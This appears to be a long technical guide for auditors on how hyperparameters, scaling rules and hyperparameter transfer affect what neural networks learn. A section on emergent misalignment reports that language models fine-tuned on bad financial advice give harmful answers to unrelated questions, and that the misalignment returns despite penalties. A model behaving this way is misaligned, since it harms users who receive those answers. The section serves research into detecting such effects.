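| Data | Network | Learning rates | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% and 91.5% |
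| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% and 76.1% |
| Two digits | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% and 95.7% |
| Digit and object | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% and 47.5% |
| Digit and object | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% and 35.4% |
| Photographs of faces | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% and 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The effect was large in the deeper image networks and small or absent in the simple fully connected ones. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with other optimisers and with rates that fell during training. Networks trained at higher rates also relied less on the background in ordinary photographs, including those in the large ImageNet collection.

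A hyperparameter search might not reveal whether a network uses the shape of the digits or their colour. On validation data that resemble the training data, a network that used only colour would score 97.5%, so one that used shape could score at most 2.5 points higher.

The upper end of each learning-rate range needs some caution, because Barsbey and colleagues stopped raising the rate when training diverged or when test accuracy fell by more than 25% in any seed. They therefore found that higher rates are better up to a limit, which they located partly by using test accuracy.

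Tuning settings other than the learning rate also helped. With ResNet18 on the coloured digits, the best accuracy was 92.2% from tuning the learning rate, and between 89.7% and 91.8% from tuning batch size, momentum, two kinds of weight penalty, an alternative loss or a method that seeks flat minima. On the two-digit images, a penalty on squared weights reached 97.1% and a change of batch size 96.6%, compared with 96.4% for the learning rate. These are each method's best values on the test itself, so gaps of a point or less mean little. On the digit-and-object images, however, the method that seeks flat minima reached only 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for the learning rate.

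High learning rates did well on several measures at once, which is the stronger claim for them. On the coloured digits, networks trained with high learning rates also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons than networks trained with any alternative except a penalty on absolute weights. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on squared weights gave the best accuracy on all three datasets.

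### Why larger steps might help

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with networks learning simple features first, whatever the learning rate. Early in training, a network therefore classifies images by colour, getting most right but missing the few whose colour is misleading. A high learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly during this stage, so the network becomes very confident, even in its mistakes.

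Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes heavily. With two classes, let $k$ be the gap between the network's scores for the class it prefers and the other class. The loss on an image is

$$\log(1+e^{-k}) \text{ if the answer is right} \qquad\qquad \log(1+e^{k}) \text{ if it is wrong}$$

Suppose five of 200 training images conflict with the colour rule. When the network's outputs have size $k = 1$, the loss is 0.31 on a right answer and 1.31 on a wrong one, so the five conflicting images contribute about 10% of the total loss. At $k = 5$ the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the five images contribute 95%. Their share of the total gradient on the network's outputs rises from 6.5% to 79%. Training then behaves almost as if the conflicting images were the whole dataset, and relying on colour leads to a high loss. At a low learning rate the outputs grow slowly, and the network can memorise the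 five exceptions while keeping its colour rule.

The arithmetic is sound, but the explanation holds only if a high learning rate produces the confidence and the resulting gradients remove the shortcut. The evidence for this is that ResNet18 networks' test accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the largest share of the loss that came from conflicting images at any point in training. Barsbey and colleagues say that their account is "far from an end-to-end, convergent explanation", which seems fair.

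The timing of the high learning rate is useful to an auditor whether or not the explanation is right. In one experiment on ordinary photographs, the researchers started at a learning rate of 0.1 and later reduced it to 0.001. Keeping the high rate for the first 1,000 steps was enough to get almost all of the benefit. An auditor should therefore look closely at the start of the schedule, including the warm-up, as well as the peak or average rate.

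### Initialisation and output scale

A network can fit its data in two ways. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values, and training mainly recombines features the network already had. In the rich or feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to produce new features. The size of the starting weights and any fixed multiplier on the output help determine which regime occurs.

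A model with two inputs, colour and shape, shows why. Let each input reach the output through two weights in a row, $u$ and $v$, both with the same starting value. The strength of the connection is $\beta = uv$. If $g$ is the rate at which strengthening the connection would reduce the loss, then with small steps

$$\frac{du}{dt} = gv, \quad \frac{dv}{dt} = gu, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = 2g\beta$$

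A connection grows in proportion to its current strength. Suppose $g$ is 1 for colour and 0.5 for shape, and keeps these values until the colour connection has grown by about 1.

- If each weight starts at 0.1, both connections start at 0.01. By the time colour has grown a hundredfold to 1, shape has grown only tenfold to 0.1. The weights on the colour path have also grown tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.
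- If each weight starts at 10, both connections start at 100. (Subtract this starting output, so that the model's prediction still begins at zero.) By the time colour has gained 1, shape has gained 0.5. The colour weights have moved only from 10 to 10.05.

The model concentrated on the stronger feature by ten to one when its starting weights were small, but by only two to one when they were large. Changing the output multiplier $s$ has the same effect as changing the starting weights, because the result depends on the starting strength $s\,uv$. A model with starting weights of 1 and a multiplier of 100 behaves like the one whose weights started at 10.

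This derivation is exact for the toy model under the stated assumptions. In a deep network, the boundary between the regimes also depends on width, learning rate and the number of layers, and the rules for scaling settings from small models to large ones are partly meant to keep the network in the feature-learning regime. Developers often write the starting scale and output multiplier into the model's code, so an auditor who reads only the list of tuned hyperparameters may miss both. These settings can affect what an auditor finds inside the network, because a network in the lazy regime may have few new features to interpret, even if it scores well.

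### Weight decay after the data are fitted

Weight decay can keep changing a network after the training loss has almost stopped falling. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data and then, much later, begins to do well on data it has not seen. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in 2022, having trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of arithmetic. In one case the network fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest of the table. Weight decay was among the most effective ways to reduce the data the networks needed to generalise.

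The usual explanation compares the size of the weights needed to memorise the training data with the size needed to learn a general rule. Once the network fits the data, the gradient of the loss is nearly zero, so weight decay becomes the main force left and pushes the network towards whichever solution has smaller weights. Memorising needs more weight for every added example, while a general rule needs about the same amount however many there are. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of squared weight per example and the rule needs 300 in total. The rule then needs less weight than memorising once there are more than 300 examples. The modular addition networks whose inner workings researchers have since analysed fit this explanation fairly well.

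Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking. A network can fit the data in the lazy regime and only later start to learn features, in which case it generalises late. Either way, the length of training matters to a search, because many search programs save money by stopping runs whose validation scores look poor. Such a program would discard a network that was about to grok.

AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use, applies weight decay separately from the gradient:

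$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

($v$ is again Adam's running average of squared gradients.) The last term removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the old weight at each step. After $t$ steps, the fraction that remains is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, their product $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00003. After about $1/0.00003$, or 33,000 steps, 37% of the old weights' original value remains. Half is gone after 23,000 steps, and 95% after 100,000. If the learning rate instead falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over those 100,000 steps, the sum of the rates halves and 22% of the original value remains.

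This calculation shows how much the old weights shrink, but it doesn't measure what the model forgets. Gradient updates restore weights that are still needed to keep the loss low, so a skill that the training data keep exercising will survive. The formula also shows that learning rate and weight decay are closely linked. A developer who tries lower learning rates without changing the weight decay also makes the network retain its early weights for longer, and may credit the result to smaller steps. Decay removes almost nothing in a short fine-tuning run. With the same decay, 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would shrink the old weights by 0.03%.

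The auditor should also check in the code which form of decay was used, because a record such as "weight decay: 0.1" doesn't show this. If the code adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient before Adam's division, weights with large gradients decay less, and the timescale above no longer applies.

A penalty on large weights can also increase reliance on a misleading feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove this in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. Suppose the true answer equals the shape feature, and colour has a correlation of 0.8 with shape. With plenty of data and no penalty, ridge regression gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.81 and 0.14, because spreading the prediction over two correlated features keeps the squared weights small.

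Bombari and Mondelli also show that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the misleading feature still rises with the penalty. A hyperparameter search that finds the best penalty, scored on data like the training data, will therefore select a model that relies to some extent on colour. But their theorem is about linear regression, and in Barsbey and colleagues' deep image networks the best penalty on squared weights improved robustness. An auditor can't assume that more weight decay makes a deep network either more or less reliant on misleading features.

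### Batch size and gradient noise

If single examples give gradients with variance $\sigma^2$ around the true value, the average over a batch of $B$ independent examples has variance $\sigma^2/B$. On the loss $ax^2/2$, this noise stops the weight from settling exactly at the minimum. In the long run its variance is

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B\,a\,(2-\eta a)}$$

When $\eta a$ is small, the spread depends almost entirely on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. Doubling both leaves the spread nearly unchanged, but if a developer changed only one of them, an auditor should expect the spread to have changed.

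Noise can also make a run unstable below the limit derived earlier. Suppose that the curvature varies between batches, with average $a$ and standard deviation $d$. Each step then multiplies the expected square of $x$, leaving aside noise that does not depend on $x$, by

$$(1-\eta a)^2 + \eta^2 d^2$$

At a learning rate of 0.1 and an average curvature of 15, below the limit of 20, the first term is 0.25. If $d$ is 10, the total is 1.25, so the swings grow. Making the batches four times as large reduces $d$ to 5 and the total to 0.5, so the swings shrink. Small batches therefore exclude some solutions in which the curvature differs between examples. Cai and colleagues derive the general version for many weights.

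They found the edge less often with small batches, but this is not clear evidence against the claim, because they also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and one of Adam's averaging constants whenever they changed the batch size. Barsbey and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they changed only the batch size, ResNet18's accuracy on the coloured digits ranged from 68% to 90%.

### Training length and the order of features

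The quadratic loss also illustrates why a network might learn features in a particular order. If the loss has two independent directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.01, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.9 in the first direction and by 0.999 in the second. The error falls to a tenth of its initial value after 22 steps in the first direction and after about 2,300 in the second. A developer who stops training after 100 steps gets a model that has learned the first direction almost perfectly but still has about 90% of its initial error in the second.

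Within the stable range, a higher learning rate speeds up learning along the shallow direction, but the network still learns the steep direction first. This is consistent with the finding that networks learn simple features first whatever the learning rate. The number of steps determines how far the network progresses from simple features to complex ones. A search that compares learning rates over a fixed number of steps therefore also compares networks at different stages of learning.

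### Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from networks that classify small images. Auditors of language models are more interested in whether training settings affect properties such as honesty or willingness to cause harm. Research on emergent misalignment partly answers this question. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. For example, developers train a well-behaved model on bad financial advice, and it begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

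Training length can affect what a network learns. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one pass through the data, 40% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned, compared with 0% before. They then repeated the training with a penalty for strengthening 20 internal features they had linked to the behaviour. A strong penalty reduced the misaligned share to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent.

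Misalignment gradually returned with further passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that other features in the same layer could now produce it. An auditor who tested the model after one pass would have seen a successful defence, but that result would not have held for a version trained for longer.

The shape of the learning-rate schedule seems to matter much less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They compared learning rates that fell smoothly, fell and restarted, or cycled up and down in one of three ways. For the smooth and restarting schedules, they also tried warm-ups of 5, 30 and 80 steps out of about 300. All runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

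Each fine-tuned model answered every test question 50 or 100 times, and other language models graded the answers from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and alignment with human values. Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs of runs where one run had both a lower training loss and a better score than the other. A large gap would mean that, under some schedule, a model had learned the narrow task equally well with less general damage.

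| Test questions | Number | Largest gap in alignment | Largest gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Everyday user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Everyday user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Some schedules looked much safer than others when tested with 24 questions, but the gap nearly vanished with 200 or more. The measure takes the largest difference among many pairs, so random error inflates it when there are few questions. A developer who tuned the schedule against a small alignment test could easily have reported that it made the model safer when it had no effect.

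Training loss predicted misalignment better than the schedule did. On the 320 questions about harm, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84, so runs with lower loss tended to be more misaligned. Choosing the run with the lowest loss on this data would therefore tend to select one of the most misaligned models. On the 200 everyday questions, the correlation was only 0.51, so loss accounted for about a quarter of the variation in score between runs.

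The result from Zhang and colleagues is evidence against the idea that any change of schedule will alter a model's character. It does not contradict Barsbey and colleagues, who found large differences between networks that all fitted their training images perfectly. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks from random weights and varied the learning rate up to several hundredfold. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that had already learned its features, made about 300 updates, and varied the learning rate by about a factor of three. Their result covers one model and one dataset, and full fine-tuning might give a different result.

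### How well established each effect is

The derivations apply to networks of any size that satisfy their assumptions, but real networks usually satisfy them only approximately. The observations are listed with the sizes of the networks researchers studied.

| Effect | Basis | Where researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rate limits curvature to $2/\eta$ | Derived for quadratic loss and full batches | A generalised form in language models of 43 to 787 million weights (Cai and colleagues) |
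| The learning rate changes which examples a network learns first | Observed, with a partial theory | Mainly a car-and-truck classifier of about 2 million weights (Kwag and colleagues) |
| High learning rates reduce reliance on misleading features | Observed; the cause is a hypothesis | Image networks of up to about 125 million weights (Barsbey and colleagues) |
| A small starting scale makes learning more selective | Derived for a toy model | |
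| AdamW's old weights fade over $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps | Derived from the update rule | |
| Weight decay helps networks generalise late | Observed, with a plausible explanation | Small transformers on arithmetic |
| The best penalty leaves some reliance on a misleading feature | Proved for ridge regression | |
| Longer fine-tuning brings misalignment back despite a penalty | Observed | A language model of 8 billion weights (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) |
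| Schedule shape adds little once training loss is known | Observed | One language model of 32 billion weights (Zhang and colleagues) |

Cai and colleagues' pretraining study measured stability and loss, while the two studies of harmful behaviour changed only the fine-tuning. None of this work shows how the learning rate or weight decay used to pretrain a model with billions of weights affects its later honesty or harmfulness. An auditor who finds an unusual pretraining setting in the search record has a reason to run a particular test but can't yet predict the result.

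## Predicting the effect of settings from small runs

A developer can use smaller runs to choose a large model's settings in two ways. In transfer, the developer builds the networks so that settings tuned on a small proxy model also suit a large one after a fixed rescaling. In fitting, the developer finds the best settings at several small sizes, fits a formula to them, and uses it to predict the best settings at the large size. Both methods produce predicted settings before the large run starts, so an auditor can check whether the developer used them and ask about any differences.

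### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. A unit in a hidden layer adds up the signals from all $n$ units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Developers usually draw the starting weights at random with variance $1/n$. The terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a sum of about 1 at any width. The changes that training makes do not cancel in this way. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the signal passing through it, so the updates line up with the signals. Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$ whatever the size of its gradient. If the signals have size 1, one step can change the sum by about

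$$\Delta h \approx \eta\, n$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, the product of learning rate and width is 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096, so a rate that suits the narrow network may be far too high for the wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports this effect in small image classifiers trained with SGD. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

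Dividing the learning rate by 16 would fix the hidden layers of the wide network, but a language model's embedding table would then learn too slowly. The table holds a list of $n$ numbers for each token, and the program looks up that list without summing over the width, so the table still needs the original learning rate. If the whole network uses a single reduced rate, a very wide model hardly learns its embeddings.

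### The maximal update parametrisation

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own rule, so that one training step changes every layer's output by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's width. The table applies the rules for Adam to a proxy model of width 256, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.003, and a target model 16 times as wide.

| Weights | Starting standard deviation, width 256 | Width 4,096 | Learning rate, width 256 | Width 4,096 |
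|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Hidden | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.003 | 0.00019 |
| Output | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.003 | 0.00019 |

The change in a hidden unit is now about 0.77 in both the proxy (256 × 0.003) and the target (4,096 × 0.00019). The output weights start smaller than usual because training pushes the hidden units in the directions that the output weights amplify. With ordinary starting weights of size $1/\sqrt n$, these aligned changes would add up to about $n \times 1/\sqrt n = \sqrt n$, which grows with width, whereas weights of size $1/n$ keep the total at about 1. For a similar reason, μP also divides the scores in a language model's attention layers by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector that those layers compare.

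An auditor with the proxy's settings can recompute the target's. Checking that the code applies the rules correctly also takes little compute. The auditor trains networks of several widths for about four steps and measures how far each layer's output has moved, which under μP should not depend on width. A wider network should also have a training loss at least as low as a narrower one's throughout training, apart from random noise, so a higher loss in the wider network suggests a mistake in the code.

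The best-known demonstration, in *Tensor Programs V*, used a random search on a proxy model of width 256 with about 40 million weights. The chosen settings were then used to train a version of GPT-3 with width 4,096 and 6.7 billion weights. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. In a separate translation experiment, copying settings from a quarter-width proxy without μP made training diverge.

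The GPT-3 comparison had two flaws, both reported in the paper. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of representing word positions from the μP model. The μP model also used 32-bit arithmetic, because it had kept diverging, while the rerun used 16-bit. The result is good evidence that settings from a tiny proxy can work at 6.7 billion weights, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the settings.

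### Depth, batch size and duration

The original theory covered only width, and *Tensor Programs V* warned that weight decay would not transfer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier rules with new ones to cover the other ways a large run differs from a small one.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Under their rule for depth, a developer who doubles the number of layers divides each layer's contribution to that total by a factor between $\sqrt 2$ and 2. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths at both ends of this range.

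The rule for batch size comes from the noise in the gradients. When batches are small, Adam's updates consist mostly of noise, and over $t$ steps a weight wanders a distance of about $\eta\sqrt t$. Batches four times as large need only a quarter as many steps for the same data, so $\sqrt t$ halves and the learning rate must double to keep the distance the same. For a longer run with the same batch size, the same reasoning gives a lower rate. If $m_B$ and $m_D$ are the factors by which batch size and training data grow, the combined rule is

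$$\eta \to \eta\,\sqrt{m_B/m_D} \qquad\qquad \lambda \to \lambda\,\sqrt{m_B/m_D}$$

Suppose the target in the table also has 16 times as much data and batches four times as large. Its hidden layers' learning rate falls by a further factor of two, to 0.00009. The width rule multiplies their weight decay by 16 and the rule for data and batch size halves it, so a decay of 0.1 in the proxy becomes 0.8 in the target. This increase follows from the rules, though it can look like an error in a search record. The number of steps rises fourfold and $\eta\lambda$ falls fourfold, so by the earlier AdamW formula the same share of the early weights remains at the end of both runs.

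Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the rules by tuning a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens and transferring the settings to one with 1.3 billion weights trained on 26 billion tokens. They compared settings shared by the whole network with separate settings for 13 kinds of component. In the small model, the shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. In the large model, the advantage of separate settings shrank to 27% or 32% (the paper gives both figures), so a developer who relied on the small model's result would have greatly overestimated the gain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the advantage shrank because the transfer was imperfect or would have shrunk in large models anyway.

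They also found a limit on what short runs can reveal. They compared 4,842 learning-rate schedules at five training lengths, and the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

### Measuring how well transfer holds

Developers often judge transfer by eye, from a graph in which the best learning rate seems to stay in the same place. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, propose measuring it. They fit the final loss of networks of width $n$ with

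$$L = L_\infty + A n^{-\alpha} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C n^{\gamma}\,(\nu - \nu^*_n)^2$$

where $\nu$ is the logarithm of the learning rate and $\nu^*_n$ its best value at that width. The best value approaches a limit, and its remaining distance from the limit shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$. One measure of transfer is how closely this formula fits the observed losses. Another is $L_\infty$, since a method could transfer neatly and still produce worse models. The third is the exponent

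$$\kappa = \alpha - 2\beta + \gamma$$

The exponent $\kappa$ describes how the penalty for a wrong learning rate changes with width, relative to the improvement $An^{-\alpha}$ that further widening could bring. The reported $\kappa$ for μP is −2.64, so making a network 16 times as wide cuts the relative penalty by a factor of about 1,500.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the calculation measures the error relative to the remaining distance $n^{-\beta}$, which also shrinks with width. The relative penalty for a fixed error, such as using twice the best rate, changes as $n^{\alpha+\gamma}$ and can grow with width even when $\kappa$ is negative. An auditor should therefore ask both which method the developer used and how large the error in the learning rate might be.

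Kalra and Barkeshli also investigated why μP works. With AdamW, μP differs from the ordinary set-up in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Almost all the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer. Raising that rate in an ordinary network made transfer about as good as under μP, and lowering it under μP brought back the instability. Weight decay made the losses easier to fit, but it made transfer less robust when data grew in proportion to the model.

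### Fitting a formula

The most detailed attempt at fitting is the Step Law. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models, using nearly a million processor-hours, and fitted these formulas for the best peak learning rate and batch size:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad\qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

$N$ is the number of weights outside the embedding table, $D$ the number of training tokens and $B$ the batch size in tokens. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens,

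$$\eta = 1.79 \times 10^{-6.417} \times 10^{3.377} \approx 0.0016 \qquad\qquad B = 0.58 \times 10^{6.281} \approx 1.1 \text{ million}$$

Doubling the model's size lowers the learning rate by 39%, while doubling the data raises it by 24% and the batch size by 49%. (One sentence in the paper states that the best learning rate increases with model size, which contradicts the formula.)

Li and colleagues fitted the law to models of 60 million to 1 billion weights and 2 billion to 100 billion tokens, but left out the largest combination as a test. They trained 120 models with that number of weights and tokens, each with different settings. The predicted settings gave a loss 0.094% above the lowest loss among them.

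Predictions from small runs succeed partly because the loss is nearly flat around the best settings. Developers can therefore miss the optimum with little increase in loss. The flatness is also a source of underspecification, since many pairs of learning rate and batch size reach almost the same loss.

The Step Law formula also assumes that the learning rate falls to 0.00001 by the end of training. When the researchers instead ended at a tenth of the peak, a common choice, the best peak rate was lower. An auditor who compares a developer's learning rate with the formula's prediction should first check the developer's final rate.

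### Outside the fitted range

In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested the Step Law on models of 0.25 to 2 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The learning rate the law predicted was too high in all 25 combinations of model size and amount of data in their main analysis, by a median factor of four. For a model with about a million weights trained on 134 million tokens, for example, the law predicts 0.0296, but the best rate was 0.0084.

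A formula of the same form still fitted well with new numbers:

$$\eta = 0.0985\,N^{-0.508}D^{0.238} \qquad\qquad B = 0.00036\,D^{0.931}$$

As in the original, the best batch size did not depend on the number of weights. But extending these formulas to a billion weights and 100 billion tokens gives a batch of 6.3 million tokens, nearly six times the Step Law's figure. A developer who had fitted only tiny models would have made a bad forecast despite the good fit. The tiny models also differed from the originals in their data, vocabulary and warm-up, and the researchers used only one seed, so size may not fully explain the gap.

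The relationship bends at larger sizes. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 707 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the best learning rates curved upwards, so a straight line fitted to the smaller runs gave too low a rate for the largest.

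Yang and colleagues explain the curve by the size of the weights. Normalisation in modern networks cancels the overall size of most weight matrices, so only their direction affects the output. Training therefore depends on the effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of a step divided by the size of the weights. Early in training the weights are still close to their initial size, so the effective rate is proportional to $\eta$. Later, weight decay balances the growth from the updates and the weights settle at a size proportional to $\sqrt\eta$, so the effective rate is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt\eta = \sqrt\eta$.

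Suppose a longer run needs half the effective rate. The developer must divide the learning rate by four if the weights have settled, but only by two if they have not. Weights settle on a timescale of $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a weight decay of 0.1 and the lowest rate tested, that is 327,680 steps, longer than any of the runs. As the best rate falls, training moves from the settled case towards the unsettled one, and the line bends.

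To measure the effect of the bend, the researchers used runs of the 707-million-weight model on smaller amounts of data to predict its best rate on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the extra training needed to make up for the prediction error.

| Cost of the shorter runs, as a share of a full search | Extra training, extending the learning rate | Extra training, extending the effective rate |
|---|---|---|
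| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The choice between data and model size as the basis for extrapolation matters most when the developer has few results. An auditor could ask for a plot of the best learning rates against data or model size. If the points for the largest runs lie above the fitted line, the forecast for the large model is probably too low.

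These studies also differ on the effect of more data. The best learning rate rises with data under the Step Law but falls in Yang and colleagues' experiments and under Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rule. This is partly because the batch size grows with the data under the Step Law, while Yang and colleagues held it fixed. But even if the batch grows as $D^{0.571}$, the square-root rule makes the learning rate change as $D^{(0.571-1)/2}$, or $D^{-0.21}$, so it still falls. Li and colleagues also kept weight decay and Adam's averaging constants fixed, which may account for some of the remaining difference. A learning rate taken from one of these formulas makes sense only with the batch size and weight decay that go with it.

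### Fitting compared with transfer

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared fitting and transfer on larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the weights for each token. For fitting, they searched for the best learning rate in models of 550 million to 3 billion weights. For transfer, they tuned a 2-billion-weight proxy and applied μP with Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rule for longer training. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

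Fitting did better than transfer at both sizes. After a final stage of training on better data, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transfer. On a Chinese counterpart, it scored 42.8% and 40.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the ordinary set-up, their models' internal signals no longer grew out of control with width, which is the problem μP was designed to solve. The growth reappeared when their calculation left out QK-Norm, the rescaling that rescued Marin's troubled run. Using separate learning rates for four groups of components, including the embeddings, hardly changed the loss.

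This conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding about embeddings and with the gains that Mlodozeniec and colleagues got from separate settings. It is hard to say why, because the experiments differ in many ways. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned more kinds of component and several settings besides the learning rate. They also developed their rule for long training with a learning rate that falls throughout, whereas Zhou and colleagues held the rate constant until the final stage. The comparison is a good reason not to treat the use of μP as proof that a large model's settings are right, but it doesn't show that fitting is always better. For an auditor, the developer's choice of method matters less than whether the developer tested its predictions at an intermediate size before the final run.

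### From loss to behaviour

These methods aim to minimise loss, which researchers can predict well. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how to estimate a language model's loss, at the end of training or at a given step, before training starts. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an early large-scale example, in which OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts are useful in an audit because a large gap between the forecast and the actual loss suggests that the run differed from the developer's account. Hugging Face's team found SmolLM3's seed error in much the same way.

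Loss is an average over all the text, so it can hide large changes in rare situations. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from a situation in which the model might deceive a user, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005. The worst prediction in Yang and colleagues' table raised the loss by 0.0066, over a hundred times as much. No forecast of average loss is precise enough to detect this change.

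Lower loss doesn't guarantee better performance on every task. The μP version of GPT-3 had a lower loss than the rerun. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored higher than the rerun with no worked examples in the prompt (73.5% against 70.8%) but lower with several (74.7% against 77.1%).

Even a perfect transfer of settings gives an auditor no grounds to assume that the large model behaves like its proxy. *Tensor Programs V* points out that transfer is useful only if the small and large networks share their best settings but compute different functions. If they computed the same function, nobody would need to train the large one. The best learning rate stabilises at modest widths, while the function keeps changing as width increases, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

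Some attempts to forecast abilities directly have worked. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less computing power, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task where simple extrapolation failed. The task, called hindsight neglect, tests whether a model evaluates a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, but GPT-4 did well.

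The forecasts of harmful behaviour start from models that already exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a limited sample of queries to estimate how likely a model is to give a dangerous answer at least once in a set of queries up to a thousand times larger. This could help an auditor who has time for only a few thousand tests, but it requires the finished model. Zhang and colleagues also compared completed runs when they found a correlation between training loss and misalignment after fine-tuning. Neither method uses a configuration to predict whether the resulting model will be honest.

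### Abilities near a threshold of scale

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which makes them look hard to predict from small runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a partial explanation. They trained many copies of the same small networks with different seeds and tested whether each copy could handle longer sequences than it had seen in training. Around certain sizes, the results split into clusters of successful and failed seeds. As the networks grew, the share of successful seeds changed gradually, even when the results for a single seed seemed to jump.

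For example, suppose that successful runs score 95% and failed runs 5%, and that the share of successful runs is 10% at one model size and 60% at the next. The average score rises from 14% to 59%, but no run scores close to 59%. A developer who trains three of the smaller models has a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of seeing three failures and concluding that models of this kind lack the ability. If the developer then trains one larger model, it has a 60% chance of acquiring the ability.

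Near such a threshold, an average over seeds is misleading and a single proxy run is close to useless. An auditor should ask for the individual results of several seeds at each size. If the results form two groups, the auditor should forecast the probability that the finished model will fall in each, and then test that model to learn which group it is in. The groups are clearest in small networks on artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how many of the important abilities of large models behave this way.

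### Whether this amounts to a theory

Researchers disagree about how significant these results are. Optimists think a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they can cite predictions that were derived mathematically before anyone tested them. The rules of μP came from an analysis of infinitely wide networks and then worked on a model with 6.7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues' account of effective learning rates implies that training without weight decay should reach about the same loss at any sufficiently high learning rate. They tested this on a model with 64 million weights, and the losses were nearly equal.

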